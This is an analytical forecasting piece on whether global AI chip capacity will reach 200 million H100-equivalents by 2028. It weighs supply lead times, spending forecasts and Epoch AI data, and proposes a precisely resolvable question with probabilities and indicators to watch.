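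A company that decides in December 2026 to build a new logic factory will therefore add nothing to chip sales in 2028. Upgrading an existing factory would probably also take too long, because the lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install them and reduce defects. The supply of advanced wafers for 2028 is largely settled, although AI companies can still compete for a larger share of it. TSMC can add packaging machines until early 2028, and developers can still start some data centers in 2027.

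Many of those data centers already have tenants. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reported Moody's estimate that, as of mid-2026, the five hyperscalers had signed about $1 trillion of data center leases that had not yet started.

Chip purchases are much less certain for 2028 than for 2027. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. About $203 billion of this is for the fiscal year that starts in February 2027, and $92 billion is for the year after. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If it sold everything it had ordered within the same year and kept the same margin, the $203 billion would support about $800 billion of revenue, or 1.7 times the current rate. The $92 billion would support only about $370 billion, so Nvidia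 has yet to order most of what it would need for growth in 2028.

Epoch AI has also argued that lead times alone will slow growth. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They would rather expand about tenfold and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last, because it requires new data centers, then power plants, then chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and growth of 2.2-fold a year would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

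The argument is about one company's compute, but it can also be applied to the world's stock. Growing from 32 million to 200 million H100e is 0.8 of a tenfold increase. If the stock doubled every nine months from mid-2026, it would pass 200 million in June 2028. Adding one year per tenfold increase would delay this by 0.8 years, to about April 2029. In the same article, Epoch AI also estimates the extra lead time at eight months per tenfold increase, and says it could be as little as four. At eight months per tenfold increase, the stock would reach 200 million around the start of 2029, and at four, in October 2028.

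Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors may not need to wait for a finished product if benchmarks become good predictors of a model's earnings. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years.

Later events also weaken the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its growth has sped up. Epoch AI originally expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer data on the largest data centers put the site at 1.7 gigawatts by January 2028. Lead times are still a good reason to doubt that companies can suddenly expand supply in 2028, but they are a poor basis for predicting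 how long a delay would be.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most published forecasts are about spending. The bank UBS raised its forecasts in November 2026 and published its first for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported that the research firm TrendForce forecast in October that nine American and Chinese cloud companies would spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The research firm Gartner, whose forecast covers all AI spending, including software and services, expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

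The last column multiplies each growth rate by 1.4, the usual yearly gain in what a dollar buys:

| Forecaster | What the figures cover | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in spending | Implied growth in additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | All AI capital spending | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| TrendForce | All capital spending by nine cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 1.6× | 2.2× |
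| Gartner | AI servers | $528 billion | $957 billion | 1.8× | 2.5× |

Only Gartner's server forecast matches a nine-month doubling, and part of its increase comes from higher memory prices, which add no computing capacity. If those prices reduced the gain in computing capacity per dollar from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold, additions would grow 2.2-fold. TrendForce expects similar AI server revenue in 2027, nearly $920 billion, and also attributes part of the growth to more expensive components, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

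The forecasters disagree partly because they include different companies. Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. S&P Global's forecast, which includes SpaceX but not CoreWeave, is for more than $1.3 trillion, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. Both figures are minimums, so they may not conflict.

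The bigger disagreement is about 2028. UBS expects AI spending of $1.5 trillion that year, only 7% more than in 2027. If compute per dollar improves by the usual factor of 1.4 a year, buyers would add about 55 million H100e in 2027 and 82 million in 2028. The sold stock would end 2028 at about 185 million, just short of the New York Times forecast. With a factor of 1.5, it would reach 200 million. Nvidia is more optimistic and expects strong demand through 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, but it has an interest in saying so.

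Europe 2031, a scenario whose compute forecast builds on the one in AI 2027, also projects a slowdown, but mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. It has the world's AI data centers growing from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with yearly growth falling from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold. If growth slows at an even pace, capacity would be about 205 gigawatts at the end of 2028, enough to power about 230 million H100e at 0.9 kilowatts each. The two forecasts' totals for 2028 differ by only about a quarter, even though UBS expects spending to slow abruptly and Europe 2031 has production slowing gradually.

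AI 2027's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 could also still come true. Additions would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year from mid-2026 to reach it, almost exactly the rate that leads to 200 million by the end of 2028.

OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and its computing capacity by more. This is weak evidence about growth in the world's total, however, because OpenAI could get there partly by renting chips that others already use.

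Public forecasting sites are less useful. The closest question is Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025). It opened in September 2025, but nobody had submitted a forecast by October. The answers range from under 15 million to over 200 million, presumably in H100e. The sold stock passed 15 million about when the question opened, so the lowest answer was already out of date.

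Another question, Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), is about the largest share a single organization will hold on the same date. In September 2025 its 85 forecasters expected 25.4%. Google owned about a quarter at the end of that year, so they were predicting little change in the largest share.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. That threshold is only twice what Grok 4 used, and a company could reach it even if the world's chip stock stopped growing.

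### A question with a definite answer

None of these questions settles whether the newspaper's forecast comes true. This one would:

*How many H100e of AI chips will Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database show as sold from the start of 2022 to December 31, 2028?*

The question needs several rules:

- The answer is the sum of the database's median estimates for the chip designers it covered in December 2026.
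- One H100e equals the H100's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations. If Epoch AI adopts another unit, the person settling the question multiplies the number of chips by their 8-bit ratings.
- Delivered chips count whether or not they are running, and retired chips stay in the total.
- The person settling the question downloads the database at noon UTC on June 29, 2029. Revisions made before then count, and later ones do not.
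- If the last quarter of 2028 is still incomplete for any designer, everyone waits for the first complete version. If there is none by the end of 2029, the question is void.

A fixed download time matters because Epoch AI often revises its data. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, has a question about the largest planned US data center that uses Epoch AI's data as of about 5 p.m. Eastern time on December 18, 2026. On the same site, the user kyubi asked about worldwide chip sales in 2026 and specified the industry association's first published figures. The association later raised its figure for 2024 from $627.6 billion to $630.5 billion, a change of less than 1%. Epoch AI's revisions can be much larger. For example, it raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36%.

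The June date leaves time for complete data. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters end after December, and the companies publish results some weeks later. When the data for late 2025 were incomplete, Epoch AI filled the gap in one power estimate by assuming that Nvidia, Google and AMD sales had kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. An estimate like this should not be used to score the forecast, because it already assumes the growth being tested.

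A question about the operating stock could use Epoch AI's count of chips sold by September 30, 2028, which allows three months for installation. The test of the nine-month pace is whether additions in calendar 2028 are at least 6.3 times those in 2026, because doubling every nine months implies that much growth over two years.

The three limits and the past trend give quite different answers. The trend sets no ceiling on purchases, but forecasts built from supply limits have recently been too low, so it would be a mistake to ignore either. Giving the limits twice as much weight as the trend, and rounding, produces these probabilities:

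| Outcome | From the limits | From the trend | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold stock reaches 200 million H100e by the end of 2028 | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| Operating stock does, with a three-month delay | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| Additions in 2028 are at least 6.3 times those in 2026 | 1% | 35% | 10% |

The same weights give a middle forecast of 220 million H100e for the sold stock, with a 90% range of 155 to 370 million. The weights are a judgment call. A forecaster who trusted only the limits would still think the stock slightly more likely than not to reach 200 million, but would almost rule out a nine-month doubling time.

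The standard way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the stock reaches 200 million and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasts for the quarters before 2028 are worth making and scoring too, because one outcome cannot show whether 70% was the right probability.

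### What to watch in 2027

The values in the third column fit additions that double every nine months. The values in the last column, except those for Rubin's share and the Colossus 2 site, would be too low even for a path to 200 million H100e sold.

| When | Indicator | Fits a nine-month doubling | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around February 2027 | 2027 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $1.3 trillion or more | under $1.0 trillion |
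| End of March 2027 | Power capacity of Colossus 2 | 1.5 gigawatts | under 1.2 gigawatts |
| Autumn 2027 | Epoch AI's count of additions in the second quarter | 15 million H100e or more | under 12 million |
| November 2027 | Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue | $190 billion or more | under $150 billion |
| November 2027 | Rubin's share of that revenue | two-thirds or more | under 40% |
| November 2027 | Nvidia's supply commitments for the following fiscal year | $365 billion or more | under $285 billion |
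| Early 2028 | New power for US AI data centers in 2027, from the grid or on-site plants | 48 gigawatts or more | under 34 gigawatts |

The revenue figures start from the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026. At the usual 1.4-fold annual gain in capacity per dollar, a nine-month doubling needs revenue to grow 1.8-fold in a year. Rubin's share of data center revenue shows whether that gain is likely. If Rubin provides twice as much capacity per dollar as Blackwell, its share would have to rise from just under a fifth to about two-thirds for the average dollar to buy 1.4 times as much. At a 40% share, the average dollar would buy only about 1.2 times as much.

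Nvidia's supply commitments are the best public sign of how much memory it has secured, because multiyear memory deals explain most of the recent increase in those commitments. But higher memory prices raise the total without adding chips. Moody's found that suppliers had already booked almost all their AI memory for 2027 and 2028, so new contracts may mostly show who gets the memory and at what price.

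The Colossus 2 figure tests whether Epoch AI's construction dates are reliable. The site had 946 megawatts in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects 1,531 by February 25, 2027. A delay at one site would be weak evidence, but similar delays at several sites would suggest that more chips were waiting for power. The national power figure matters more, but it will be harder to settle because research firms count different sites.

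UBS lists some earlier warning signs: slower revenue growth at AI developers, cloud companies using less of their capacity, and too little extra use as AI gets cheaper. It thinks delays and mergers among the smaller companies that rent out AI chips are more likely than a collapse in spending. Those companies account for about 8% of the AI spending it counts, so even if they stopped buying, the direct loss would be smaller than the uncertainty in any of the three limits. A cut by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta would matter far more, and their plans for 2027 are due in the first weeks of the year.
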